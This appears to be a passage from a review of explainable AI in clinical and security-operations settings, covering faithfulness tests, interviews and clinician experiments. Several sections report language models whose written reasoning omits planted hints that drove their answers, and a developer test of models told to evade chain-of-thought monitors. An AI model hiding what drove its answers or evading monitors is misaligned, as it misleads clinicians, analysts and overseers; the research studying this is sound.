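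Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2020) ran removal and stability tests on security models, including detectors of Android malware and malicious PDF files. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, they report that explanation methods with access to a model's internal calculations generally did better than methods that only probe it from outside, such as LIME and SHAP. SOCs often buy their detection tools from a vendor, so they may only be able to use methods that probe from outside.

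*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a method for finding shortcuts that nobody had planted. Trustee trains a small decision tree to imitate a network-security model, so that an expert can read the tree's rules and judge whether they would hold outside the training data. It exposed shortcuts in models that had seemed highly accurate. If every attack in a training set came from the same laboratory computer, for instance, a detector could score almost perfectly by recognising that computer's settings, but it would miss the same attack from any other computer.

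A tree like this is only an approximation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that every explanation that uses a second, simpler model has this problem. If the second model matched the first completely, the first would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. The second model must therefore be unfaithful, or its faithfulness must be unknown. This is a good argument against expecting a perfect short explanation, but judging from Trustee, an imperfect one can still be useful. A tree that imitates a detector badly in most respects may still reveal that the detector depends on one computer's settings, which a researcher can confirm by changing them.

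### Removing what a written rationale cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written explanations from three language models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were faithful. Each model answered 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, using up to five reasoning steps and quoting the words of the question on which it based each step. The researchers then blanked out those words, one step at a time, and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of steps.

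They also report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, and treat this as likely evidence that the reasoning was a rationalisation after the fact. Their numbers don't support such a strong reading, because they calculated the rate of improvement only among questions the model had first got wrong, and the rate of harm only among those it had got right. ChatGPT-5 got only 8 of the 100 questions wrong, so a few lucky changes produce a high rate of improvement. Across all questions, accuracy fell slightly for all three models when text was missing.

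The second row of the table above shows why the 10% figure is also hard to interpret. If a patient's cough and X-ray each suffice for a diagnosis of pneumonia, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model used both. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test on six models and 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. In one question, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose an answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed its answer but removing the facial features did not, so by this test the answer did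 not depend on the facial features.

Surprisingly, cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language. But an uncertain model may change its answer whatever the researchers remove. OpenBioLLM, the least accurate of the six models, gave the same answer in only 73% of runs when asked the same question ten times. Removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time, about what one would expect if the removals had no effect. Across the six models, removals also changed answers more often in models that were less consistent to begin with.

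The lists of cited concepts were much less stable than the answers. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, the lists overlapped by 3% to 14% on average, although some of the differences may be the same idea in different words. A clinician who asked twice could easily get the same diagnosis with apparently different reasons.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, deal with noise by collecting 30 responses before each edit and 30 after. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 responses. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't match what it did with them. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. "The names misled the model" is a good explanation because it correctly predicts the effect of renaming them.

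Karvonen and colleagues then had another language model predict the effects of such edits. It did no better with any of three tools that read the target model's internal activity than with the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never detected that the feature caused the behaviour. These experiments used chats and code. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that compares a model's internal activity with its written reasoning.

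Some evidence suggests that written reasoning is more faithful on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model may not need written steps to answer an easy question, so the steps can be wrong or irrelevant without affecting the answer. In Bolla and colleagues' data, cited concepts mattered more on harder questions, but the hardest group had only 23 questions, and the models were also less reliable on them.

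### Planting a hint

A hint in the prompt is the language-model equivalent of a planted shortcut. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the answer switches to A, the hint almost certainly caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

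Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate varied widely with the type of hint. It was 79.4% for supposedly stolen answer keys, 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer.

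Afolabi and colleagues used a blunter hint in their medical questions, stating that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, the three models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. It is debatable whether a model should ignore such a direct statement from its user, but a reader of the explanation would want to know that the answer came from the hint.

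The test is still useful for newer models. Anthropic had said in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, that its recent models followed such hints too rarely for the test to be informative. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, and found that all of them still sometimes switched to the wrong answer. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones. The GPT-5.6 models had some of the highest rates, and their reasoning rarely mentioned the hint. In every model, the reasoning was more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one.

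The exact percentages from these tests are unreliable. Young used more explicit hints and got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the original figure. The Redwood researcher also failed to replicate the original figure, and found that an older and a newer Claude model graded the same reasoning very differently. For many of the newest models, outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may have appeared in the full reasoning. Despite all these changes in method, the tests still found that reasoning often omits a decisive hint.

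Developers' assessments of their own models' reasoning differ. Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of its later behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's, based mainly on tests in which the model was told to evade monitors. Neither assessment measures whether a clinician or an analyst would learn from the reasoning what drove a particular answer.

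Operators may also see less of a model's reasoning than the researchers do. Lack and colleagues note that many products hide the chain of thought or show a summary written by a smaller model. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search is crude, and a final answer is usually shorter than the reasoning behind it, but someone who read only the answers would still have missed most of these references.

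Real records contain many hints, such as "probably benign" in a referral letter or an earlier analyst's label marking an alert as a false alarm. If a model copies that opinion and then justifies it from the scan or the logs, the operator will think she has two independent judgements when she has only one. The experiments used exam questions with a single planted hint, so they don't show how often this happens in a hospital or a SOC.

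Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything to influence the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions that reached an answer through a plainly illogical step. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded its own solutions in a separate session, it flagged a step in all 13 solutions that humans had confirmed as faulty. It also flagged 40 of the other 56, so its flags are weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that the strongest models are aware of their errors. They would also be a poor filter for a busy reader.

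### Faithful, useful, or both

Readers can misunderstand even a faithful explanation. Suppose the explanation for a cancer model's score lists "previous visits to the oncology clinic +0.3", and those visits did raise the score. A physician might read this as a medical reason for concern, but the model may have learned only that patients whom doctors already suspect of having cancer often turn out to have it. Physicians would notice this shortcut only if they were looking for one.

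As Fok and Weld argue, an unfaithful explanation can also help with a single decision if the reader can check its claims. The newborn's cleft palate did not affect GPT-4o-mini's answer, but a doctor can see it, and it is a known feature of DiGeorge syndrome.

An unfaithful rationale may cause harm in later cases. If a model's rationales cite the backup vendor's list of servers for a week, an analyst may conclude that the model always checks servers against that list. The next time the model labels an alert benign, she may skip the check herself, even though the model's output never depended on the list.

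## Interviews and surveys: what clinicians and analysts want explained

Technical tests can show whether an explanation matches the model, but not whether it tells clinicians or security analysts what they need to know. To learn that, researchers have mostly asked the clinicians and analysts themselves. Most of the studies involve between 5 and 25 people, who look at a prototype or sample cases and talk about what they would want. These interviews are good for finding information that an explanation lacks. They are weaker evidence that adding it would improve decisions, because the researchers rarely recorded participants' decisions or included cases with known AI errors.

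### How clinicians reason

A clinician usually begins with several conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (the differential diagnosis) and looks for findings that separate them. Sudden chest pain could come from a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung or a strained muscle. The pain doesn't help her choose between them, however much weight a model gives it, but a swollen calf makes the clot more likely. So she wants to know why the model prefers one condition to the others, what counts against it and which test would settle the question. A list of the factors that raised one disease's score gives her only part of this.

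In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) studied an explanation that presents evidence on both sides. They interviewed five psychologists from the nine-person screening team at a Danish internet clinic. The psychologists use applicants' questionnaires to prepare for an interview and choose a treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. In one-hour sessions, they thought aloud while using an AI model that predicted the choice of treatment for invented patients.

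One of these patients, Jane, has low mood and little energy but also dreads meetings and social events, so either depression or social phobia could be her main problem. The psychologist can switch between treatments, and for each one the interface lists the questionnaire scores and personal details that support it on one side and those that count against it on the other. The model also repeats each prediction 100 times, randomly switching off 5% of its internal units each time, and a plot shows how much the results vary. A wider spread means a less certain prediction.

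According to Kelly and colleagues, the two lists matched how the psychologists reason, and the plots matched the ambiguity the psychologists expect in such cases. A psychologist can also act on the lists. If Jane's social anxiety scores count against depression, the psychologist can ask in the interview which problem came first.

The psychologists also liked that the model combined individual answers into scores for questionnaires they already knew, such as the PHQ-9 for depression. Because these scores look familiar, a psychologist could mistake them for the usual totals and misjudge what they take into account. The ordinary PHQ-9 score adds up nine answers with equal weight, whereas the model learns a weight for each answer and can reduce some to zero.

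The psychologists would trust the model only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. Before relying on it in more complex cases, they wanted it to use written information as well as questionnaire scores. They also wanted continuing evidence of its performance. On patients whose data wasn't used to train it, the model matched the clinic's choice of treatment 79% of the time, averaged across the four treatments.

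That figure measures agreement with colleagues, because the model had learned from treatment choices made at the same clinic. This may also explain some of the match between the model's explanations and the psychologists' reasoning. None of the five had used AI in routine work, and the patients were invented, so the interviews don't show whether the trust the psychologists described would have been justified.

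### Patient context and known limits

A model may also lack information that the clinician has. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians wanted to see the main factors behind a prediction so that they could compare them with their own judgement, especially when they disagreed with the prediction. They also wanted to know what information the model didn't use. For example, a model may issue a warning when a patient's blood pressure drops because it has no record of the sedative a nurse gave ten minutes earlier. If the explanation lists the inputs, the clinician can notice that the drug is missing and discount the warning.

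Other questions concern the tool as a whole. For *"Hello AI"* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Besides reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the system's known strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to do best, and what they called its point of view, such as how strict it was in borderline cases. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

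A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to choose the higher of two possible cancer grades can allow for it. She could do the same with an AI system if she knew its tendency, but she can't learn that from heat maps on individual slides, because the tendency only becomes visible over many slides. She needs a summary of how the system's grades compare with those of a panel of experts.

People also ask for things other than explanations, such as human review of an AI's decisions. Bjelogrlic and colleagues held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a mixed panel of staff, patients, carers and students. Of the 31 people they first selected, 11 were health professionals. Human review of automated decisions was the form of transparency that the most participants (84%) considered critical. Participants also demanded more transparency as the AI's role moved from giving information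 to recommending treatment. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on explanation methods and their limits did not substantially change these demands.

The same workshops show a problem with asking people what they value. In an early questionnaire, 25 of 29 participants rated AI transparency as important or very important, although 13 had never come across the idea, so at least nine people endorsed something that was new to them. Most people will agree that transparency matters if a researcher asks, but their agreement is little help in predicting which information they would use on a busy ward.

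### What analysts ask of an alert

Security analysts reason about events instead of symptoms, and they usually have to distinguish an attack from harmless activity that resembles one. To do this, they need asset context, which is knowledge of what is normal for the machine: who uses it, what it is for and which programs should run on it. A SOC manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, by Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), described a language model that kept flagging nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night can indicate data theft, and the model had no data showing that the company had scheduled these.

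In *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov asked ten people who worked in or supported one SOC to compare two alerts for a port scan, in which one machine probes another for open connections. The first came from a conventional rule that raises an alert when a machine sends more than 50 packets of a certain kind in one second. Participants could see exactly what had triggered the alert by reading the rule. The second came from a neural network, and participants saw it without an explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation.

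The SHAP table listed the network's three most influential inputs: a protocol label (0.18), a time-to-live of 254 (0.14) and a window size of zero (0.09). One participant welcomed this because LIME and SHAP pointed to values they would never have thought to check. But an unfamiliar input could also be a shortcut the network learned from its training data. A packet's time-to-live depends partly on the sender's operating system and on how many routers the packet has passed through, so a value of 254 might be typical only of the computers that produced the training attacks.

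Participants in Eriksson and Grov's study did not think that SHAP or LIME explained enough for them to make a decision. They said a good alert should give them something to act on and state what kind of attack the system was meant to detect. They wanted to know whether the traffic was internal or external, and where the sensor was, since a sensor behind a firewall captures only some of the traffic. They also asked what colleagues had concluded about earlier alerts of the same type and how often the rule or model had been right. Eriksson and Grov had expected to hide details of the model because they thought only data scientists needed them. They changed their minds because many participants wanted to know more about the model than SHAP and LIME provided.

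The interviews in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023) covered more kinds of security work. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues showed 18 practitioners four forms of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar examples and the past behaviour of the file or address in question. Practitioners thought highlighted features could help them check whether a model was working correctly. But to respond to an attack, they also needed to know how the event related to earlier ones and what to do next. Some feared explanations would overload or mislead analysts.

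Practitioners didn't always find conventional rules easier to understand than machine learning, particularly when a rule was complex or someone else had written it. Few considered resistance to attackers a key factor in choosing a tool. According to Mink and colleagues, only four participants listed alert analysis among their tasks, while eight listed reverse engineering (taking malicious programs apart to see how they work). What they want from explanations may therefore differ from what analysts with a queue of alerts want.

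### Next steps and attack stages

*Too Much to Trust?*, by Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), studies SOC analysts through an online survey of 248 people and 24 interviews, with the detailed findings coming mainly from the interviews. During triage, analysts wanted concrete signs of an attack, such as a known malicious address, and a recommended next step. Several said they would skip long explanations, graphs or detailed feature scores at that point. A 92% confidence score for a phishing email would mean more to them if they could see which log entries or past incidents supported it.

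Analysts also wanted explanations to connect related alerts. An attack often has several stages. An intruder may steal a password, gain administrator rights, move to other machines and then copy data out. A single alert shows only one of these steps, so the analyst has to find out whether the others have happened. A phishing email is more urgent if the person who opened it gained administrator rights an hour later.

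An explanation that joins events into a story can easily go beyond the evidence, as an example from Rastogi and colleagues does. The example has three log entries: a login as "admin" fails, a user with that name later obtains full control of the machine, and the machine connects to an outside address. The sample explanation describes this as "initial brute-force access" followed by a gain in privileges and possible data theft. But brute force means guessing many passwords, and the log shows only one attempt, which failed. The explanation also assigns the sequence to a Windows command-line technique, although the entries look like they come from a Linux system.

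Many analysts would probably prefer this story to three lines of log because it is shorter to read and sounds like something a colleague would write. But an analyst who accepted it would have no reason to ask how the intruder got in, and might block password guessing while leaving the actual entry point open. A more careful version would link each stage to its log entry and state that the log shows one failed login but not how the user later gained access.

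### Triage staff and detection engineers

Many SOCs divide their analysts into tiers. Tier 1 staff triage alerts, Tier 2 staff investigate the ones Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 staff search for hidden attacks and refine detection rules. Some SOCs also have detection engineers, who write and tune the rules and models. A triage analyst needs to decide whether one event is an attack, while a detection engineer needs to know why the system raised an alert and others like it, and whether changing the rule or model would let real attacks through.

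Rastogi and colleagues found that Tier 1 analysts preferred short summaries with a recommended action, while Tier 2 analysts wanted an account of how alerts were connected. Tier 3 analysts wanted to know how the model worked, how uncertain it was and how it behaved over time. Only four of the 24 interviewees belonged to Tier 3, though the divisions sound plausible. Thurner and colleagues interviewed nine security engineers, many of whom said that rules need careful tuning. One had used a language model to write rules and found that it mixed up different products. The interviews were about language models in general, so they don't show what those engineers would want in an explanation of an alert.

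Mink and colleagues' distinction between checking the model and understanding the attack fits these two jobs fairly well. Triage analysts still need to know something about the model, though, since many of Eriksson and Grov's participants asked for this. It may be better to tell them during training than while they are handling an alert.

The explanations people want depend on their experience as well as their role. Several analysts with more than three years in a SOC told Rastogi and colleagues that step-by-step guidance was less relevant to them, but thought it would help newcomers. One said an explanation could act like a colleague talking a junior analyst through the alert. This could help teach newcomers, but they are also less likely to notice when the guidance is wrong.

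### Preferred explanations and better decisions

Practitioners worry about following AI too readily. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people between January 2025 and April 2026, including seven analysts, nine engineers and six managers. Each designed an ideal workflow that used language models, then rated five risks by impact and likelihood. In almost all of the interviews, participants rated over-reliance as the greatest risk, above hallucination, where a model invents information. They mainly feared that an analyst would accept a wrong "benign" label and miss an attack. One security chief said their team had gone from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

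The researchers supplied and defined the five risks, so the ranking is less spontaneous than it may appear. They left out attacks on the language model itself, such as hidden instructions in the text it reads, but many participants brought these up anyway. Everyone in the study had used language models, so it didn't include people who refuse to use them. Still, participants gave specific reasons, including time pressure, tiredness and the habit of skipping checks after a tool has been right many times. A few admitted that they didn't always check the tool's output.

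A majority wanted language models to err on the side of raising false alarms and leave the final check to people. Practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study, by contrast, considered false alarms the overwhelming problem with machine learning tools. The two groups were judging different uses: a detector that examines every event can produce more false alarms than a team can handle, while a language model that reviews alerts somebody has already selected can err toward caution with less risk of this.

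Many of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought explanations would reduce over-reliance, and they asked for reasoning and sources they could verify. Others doubted this. One analyst warned that source citations aren't always reliable, and an engineer had seen language models give sound reasoning for wrong answers. If they are right, an explanation that satisfies the analyst could increase the over-reliance it was meant to prevent. Interviews can't settle this disagreement, because participants were describing how they thought they would react.

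Rastogi and colleagues found that analysts were willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. They present this as an argument for better explanations, but it is also a concern. One analyst suggested that information that was right 60% of the time could still save time in about 60% of cases, because analysts would learn when to believe it. That works only if analysts can tell which 60% is right. Otherwise, they must either check every case, which saves little time, or accept many errors.

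The same paper contains a "Trust–Explainability curve", in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. The researchers made it by coding statements from interviews for trust and level of detail, then averaging the trust scores. The curve therefore summarises what analysts said they would trust and doesn't measure how well they would decide. People who describe themselves as sceptical of AI don't always behave that way when they use it. To find out whether a preferred explanation helps, researchers have to give people some wrong outputs and see whether they reject them.

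### Whether experts can explain their own decisions

Developers might try to make explanations more useful by imitating how experts justify their decisions, for instance by training a language model on analysts' case notes. This assumes that experts can explain their decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested that assumption in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* They gave 12 analysts in one European SOC six alerts from the SOC's own records. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each alert was true or false and write down why, using their usual tools and no help from AI.

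The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases (83%), but gave a valid explanation in only 22 of those 60 (37%). The abstract's figure of 39% appears to leave out three right decisions for which analysts wrote no explanation. Results for five of the alerts were as follows:

| What set off the alert | True or false alarm | Right decisions, out of 12 | Right, with a valid explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
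| The company's own scheduled security scan | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic, which a firewall rule allowed | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True | 9 | 5 |
| An unstable wireless connection | False | 9 | 3 |
| An infected file, already quarantined | True | 10 | 4 |

The table omits the sixth alert because the paper's main text counts it as a false alarm, while a footnote calls it a true one. If the footnote is correct, the analysts made the right decision in at most 54 of 72 cases (75%), which would still leave the gap between decisions and explanations.

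The gap was clearest with the developers' traffic, where eleven analysts correctly dismissed the alert but only one gave the right reason. Some said the activity simply felt normal. For the company's own scan, most analysts could point to a record in the asset database that identified the machine as a scanner. Analysts seem to have explained their decisions better when a single, easily found fact settled the matter.

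Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts often decide by intuition. The results may also reflect how hard it is to write a good explanation in five minutes per alert. The researchers also set a strict standard, rejecting explanations that only repeated the alert's name or said that the security software had recognised the file as malicious. They accept that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it poorly. More experienced or more confident analysts did not reliably write better explanations. Three of the best performers had different backgrounds, but all three compared several log fields and checked them against the asset database.

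If case notes in other SOCs resemble these answers, a language model trained on them would learn to attach vague or wrong reasons to mostly correct decisions. Analysts might find its explanations convincing because they would sound like the analysts' own. But the explanations would be of little use for checking decisions, since "this looks normal" doesn't point to anything a reader could look up. It would be better to train the model on the fact that settled each case, such as the database record of the scanner, confirmed by someone who knows the network.

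The analysts also complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the asset database. Copying the machine's role and owner into the alert would save them the search. None of the clinical studies described here tested whether clinicians can explain their own decisions, so the 37% figure, which comes from one SOC, shouldn't be applied to doctors. Clinicians still have reason to ask how well they explain their own decisions before they use consultation notes as a model for AI explanations.

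### One alert for two readers

The earlier example of the finance laptop that ran an encoded script at 02:14 can show how the choice of reader changes an explanation. Suppose the AI system shows the analyst how each input changed its estimate that the event is malicious:

The model gives the alert a 91% probability of being benign. Its average estimate of the probability that an alert is malicious is 0.39. For this alert, resemblance to backup software lowers the estimate by 0.42 and the program's being signed lowers it by 0.17, while the new server raises it by 0.21 and the time, 02:14, raises it by 0.08. The final estimate is 0.09.

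The numbers add up correctly, but the list leaves out who uses the laptop, what the script sent, which server received it and what to do next. The omission most likely to mislead is whose signature "signed program" refers to. In this example, the signature belongs to the Windows tool that ran the script. An attacker's script would run in the same tool, so the signature doesn't show who wrote the script. An analyst could easily mistake it for the backup vendor's signature, which would be much better evidence that the script is harmless.

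A version for the triage analyst could read:

> This alert is probably benign (91%), but it involves a server that is not on the backup vendor's list. At 02:14, an encoded script on a payroll clerk's laptop sent 40 MB to that server, which no company machine had contacted before. The script closely resembles the approved backup software, but backups from this laptop normally start at 23:00 and go to two listed servers. If this is an attack, data may already have left the network. The laptop's logs show no earlier stage this week, but this search did not cover email. The next step is to ask the backup team whether the vendor has added a server, and to disconnect the laptop and escalate if nobody can confirm this within ten minutes. Links to the script, the connection record and the vendor's list are attached.

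The analyst can now compare two explanations for the event and check the fact that separates them. This version leaves out the feature scores, the model's training data and its past performance, most of which she doesn't need now. It also leaves out which facts the model used, and this could mislead her. The model had data showing that the server was new but had no access to the vendor's list. She might assume that the 91% already took the list into account, conclude that the problem was minor, and dismiss the alert. Adding "The model did not check this list" would prevent that.

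The detection engineer needs a different account of the same alert:

> Version 4.2 of the model was trained on six months of data from office computers, with no data from laptops used at home. Its estimate was low mainly because the script resembles backup software (−0.42). Without the matching text, the same script scores 0.64, above the 0.50 threshold for a malicious label. One known fault is that "signed program" refers to the Windows tool that runs scripts. Over 90 days, 212 alerts had the same match, and analysts closed all of them as benign. The proposed change would let the match lower the estimate only if the server is on the vendor's list. Before release, the change would be tested on the 212 alerts and on 30 simulated attacks.

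The engineer can see that an attacker might avoid detection by copying text from the backup software. She can also see that the score understates the match's effect, because removing the match raises the estimate by 0.55, not 0.42. This version leaves out the laptop's owner and the steps for handling the possible theft, so somebody else must deal with the alert in the meantime.

The record's most misleading omission is how the analysts reached their 212 decisions. If they investigated only nine of the alerts and closed the other 203 because the model had labelled them benign, the record would mostly repeat the model's labels. Even if a quarter of the 212 alerts were real attacks, nine chosen at random would all be harmless about 7% of the time. An engineer who tested her change against these decisions would favour whichever version best matched the old model. Before using them, she should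 ask analysts to investigate a larger random sample without seeing the model's labels.

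## Experiments with clinicians: scores, heat maps and similar cases

The security staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether explanations would reduce over-reliance. Experiments can test this by comparing how often people with and without an explanation follow outputs known to be wrong. Many experiments with clinicians concern models that analyze images.

### A model built to be wrong

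For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The participants read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

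Two of the nine vignettes came without AI, to measure how accurate clinicians were alone. Six came with a model's scores for the three diseases, and a random half of the participants also saw heat maps. Three of those six used a standard model, and the other three used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that actually predicted age. The researchers presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over got high scores whether or not they had the disease.

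| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from working alone, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | – |
| Standard model, scores only | 76% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model, scores and heat maps | 77% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, scores only | 62% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, scores and heat maps | 64% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased scores harmed diagnosis about four times as much as the standard scores helped it. According to the medical news service MDedge, most of the harm came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed more diseases the patients didn't have.

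Heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that heat maps did not mitigate the harm, but their result is less definite than that. The interval for the difference, from −2.7 to 7.2 points, includes everything from a slight worsening to a recovery of nearly two-thirds of the loss.

On these averages, unexplained scores would do more harm than good if more than 20% of cases involved a biased prediction. With heat maps, the threshold would be 33%. The difference between the thresholds is no more certain than the 2.3 points it partly depends on, but both thresholds are low enough to worry a hospital whose model is unreliable for one large group of patients, such as the elderly.

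The heat maps for the disguised age model did contain a clue, because they highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low density is a sign of age. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a patch outside them should have been good reason to doubt the score. But to reach that conclusion, a clinician had to know that the colours showed what had influenced the model, notice that they lay on bone, and decide that this was a fault in the model and not merely an untidy picture. Then she had to disregard a score that might have matched her own suspicion. A sentence such as "this score mainly reflects bone density, which falls with age" would have identified the evidence that the heat map only located.

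Heat maps from sound models are often imprecise too, as the comparison with radiologists' outlines showed. Clinicians who have seen a few stray patches over healthy tissue may reasonably stop treating such patches as warnings about the model.

Other experiments have found that heat maps do little to expose errors. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

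### Distrust that did not protect anyone

*Do as AI Say* (Gaube and colleagues, 2021) tested whether clinicians who are sceptical of AI resist its errors. In the study, 265 physicians diagnosed patients from chest X-rays with the help of written advice, some of which was wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI.

Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it. Yet wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, cite this as a gap between perception and behaviour, in which clinicians may say they doubt AI advice but still rely on it.

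This experiment did not compare explanations, and it predates the spread of chatbots, so clinicians' opinions of AI may have changed since. But a hospital that surveyed those radiologists would have found that they thought less of AI advice, and might have concluded that over-reliance was not a risk. The result also suggests that part of the problem is not specific to AI, because wrong advice labelled as human also did harm.

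### Marked regions against typical cases

In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. One group of physicians saw a local explanation, which marked the part of the patient's own image that supported the advice. The other saw a global explanation, which compared the image with typical examples of the disease. The experiment ran in 2022 with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists.

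When the AI's advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations, which marked the image, and 85.3% of the time with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Marking the image therefore led more physicians to accept good advice, but the type of explanation made little difference to how many rejected bad advice.

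Both figures for wrong advice are alarming, though some of these physicians would have misread the image without any advice. Prinster and colleagues also compared the two explanations only with each other, so we can't tell from the results whether either was better than a diagnosis without an explanation.

Physicians spent less time considering advice that came with a local explanation. The type of explanation had no clear effect on how confident they felt or how useful they found the AI, so Kraft and colleagues describe its influence as largely unconscious. Physicians may have decided faster because a marked region is easier to check, or because it looks more convincing. If it just looks more convincing, we would expect them to accept more wrong advice too. The 2.5-point difference is in that direction but is too small to show which cause is more likely.

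### When heat maps have helped

Some experiments have found clear benefits. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of diseased images flagged and the share of healthy images cleared, was 79.1% for radiologists with an unexplained AI and 83.8% for those who also saw explanations. Both groups flagged 90.4% of the diseased images, so the gain must have come from the healthy ones. These figures imply that radiologists cleared about 68% of the healthy images without explanations and 77% with them.

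This improvement is useful because each false alarm can lead to another scan. It is also larger than the effect of heat maps with Jabbour and colleagues' standard model, perhaps because heat maps are better suited to finding visible lesions. A radiologist can look at the highlighted spot and see that nothing is there. Diagnosing the cause of respiratory failure also requires the patient's history and blood tests, which a heat map on the X-ray can't help her check.

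Jin and colleagues (2024) found that heat maps added almost no benefit to the AI's predictions. Ud Din and colleagues report that 35 neurosurgeons in the study graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy at each stage was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. Of the decisions they changed after seeing the heat map, 31% changed for the worse. The neurosurgeons had already considered the prediction when they saw the heat map, so it had less room to improve their accuracy.

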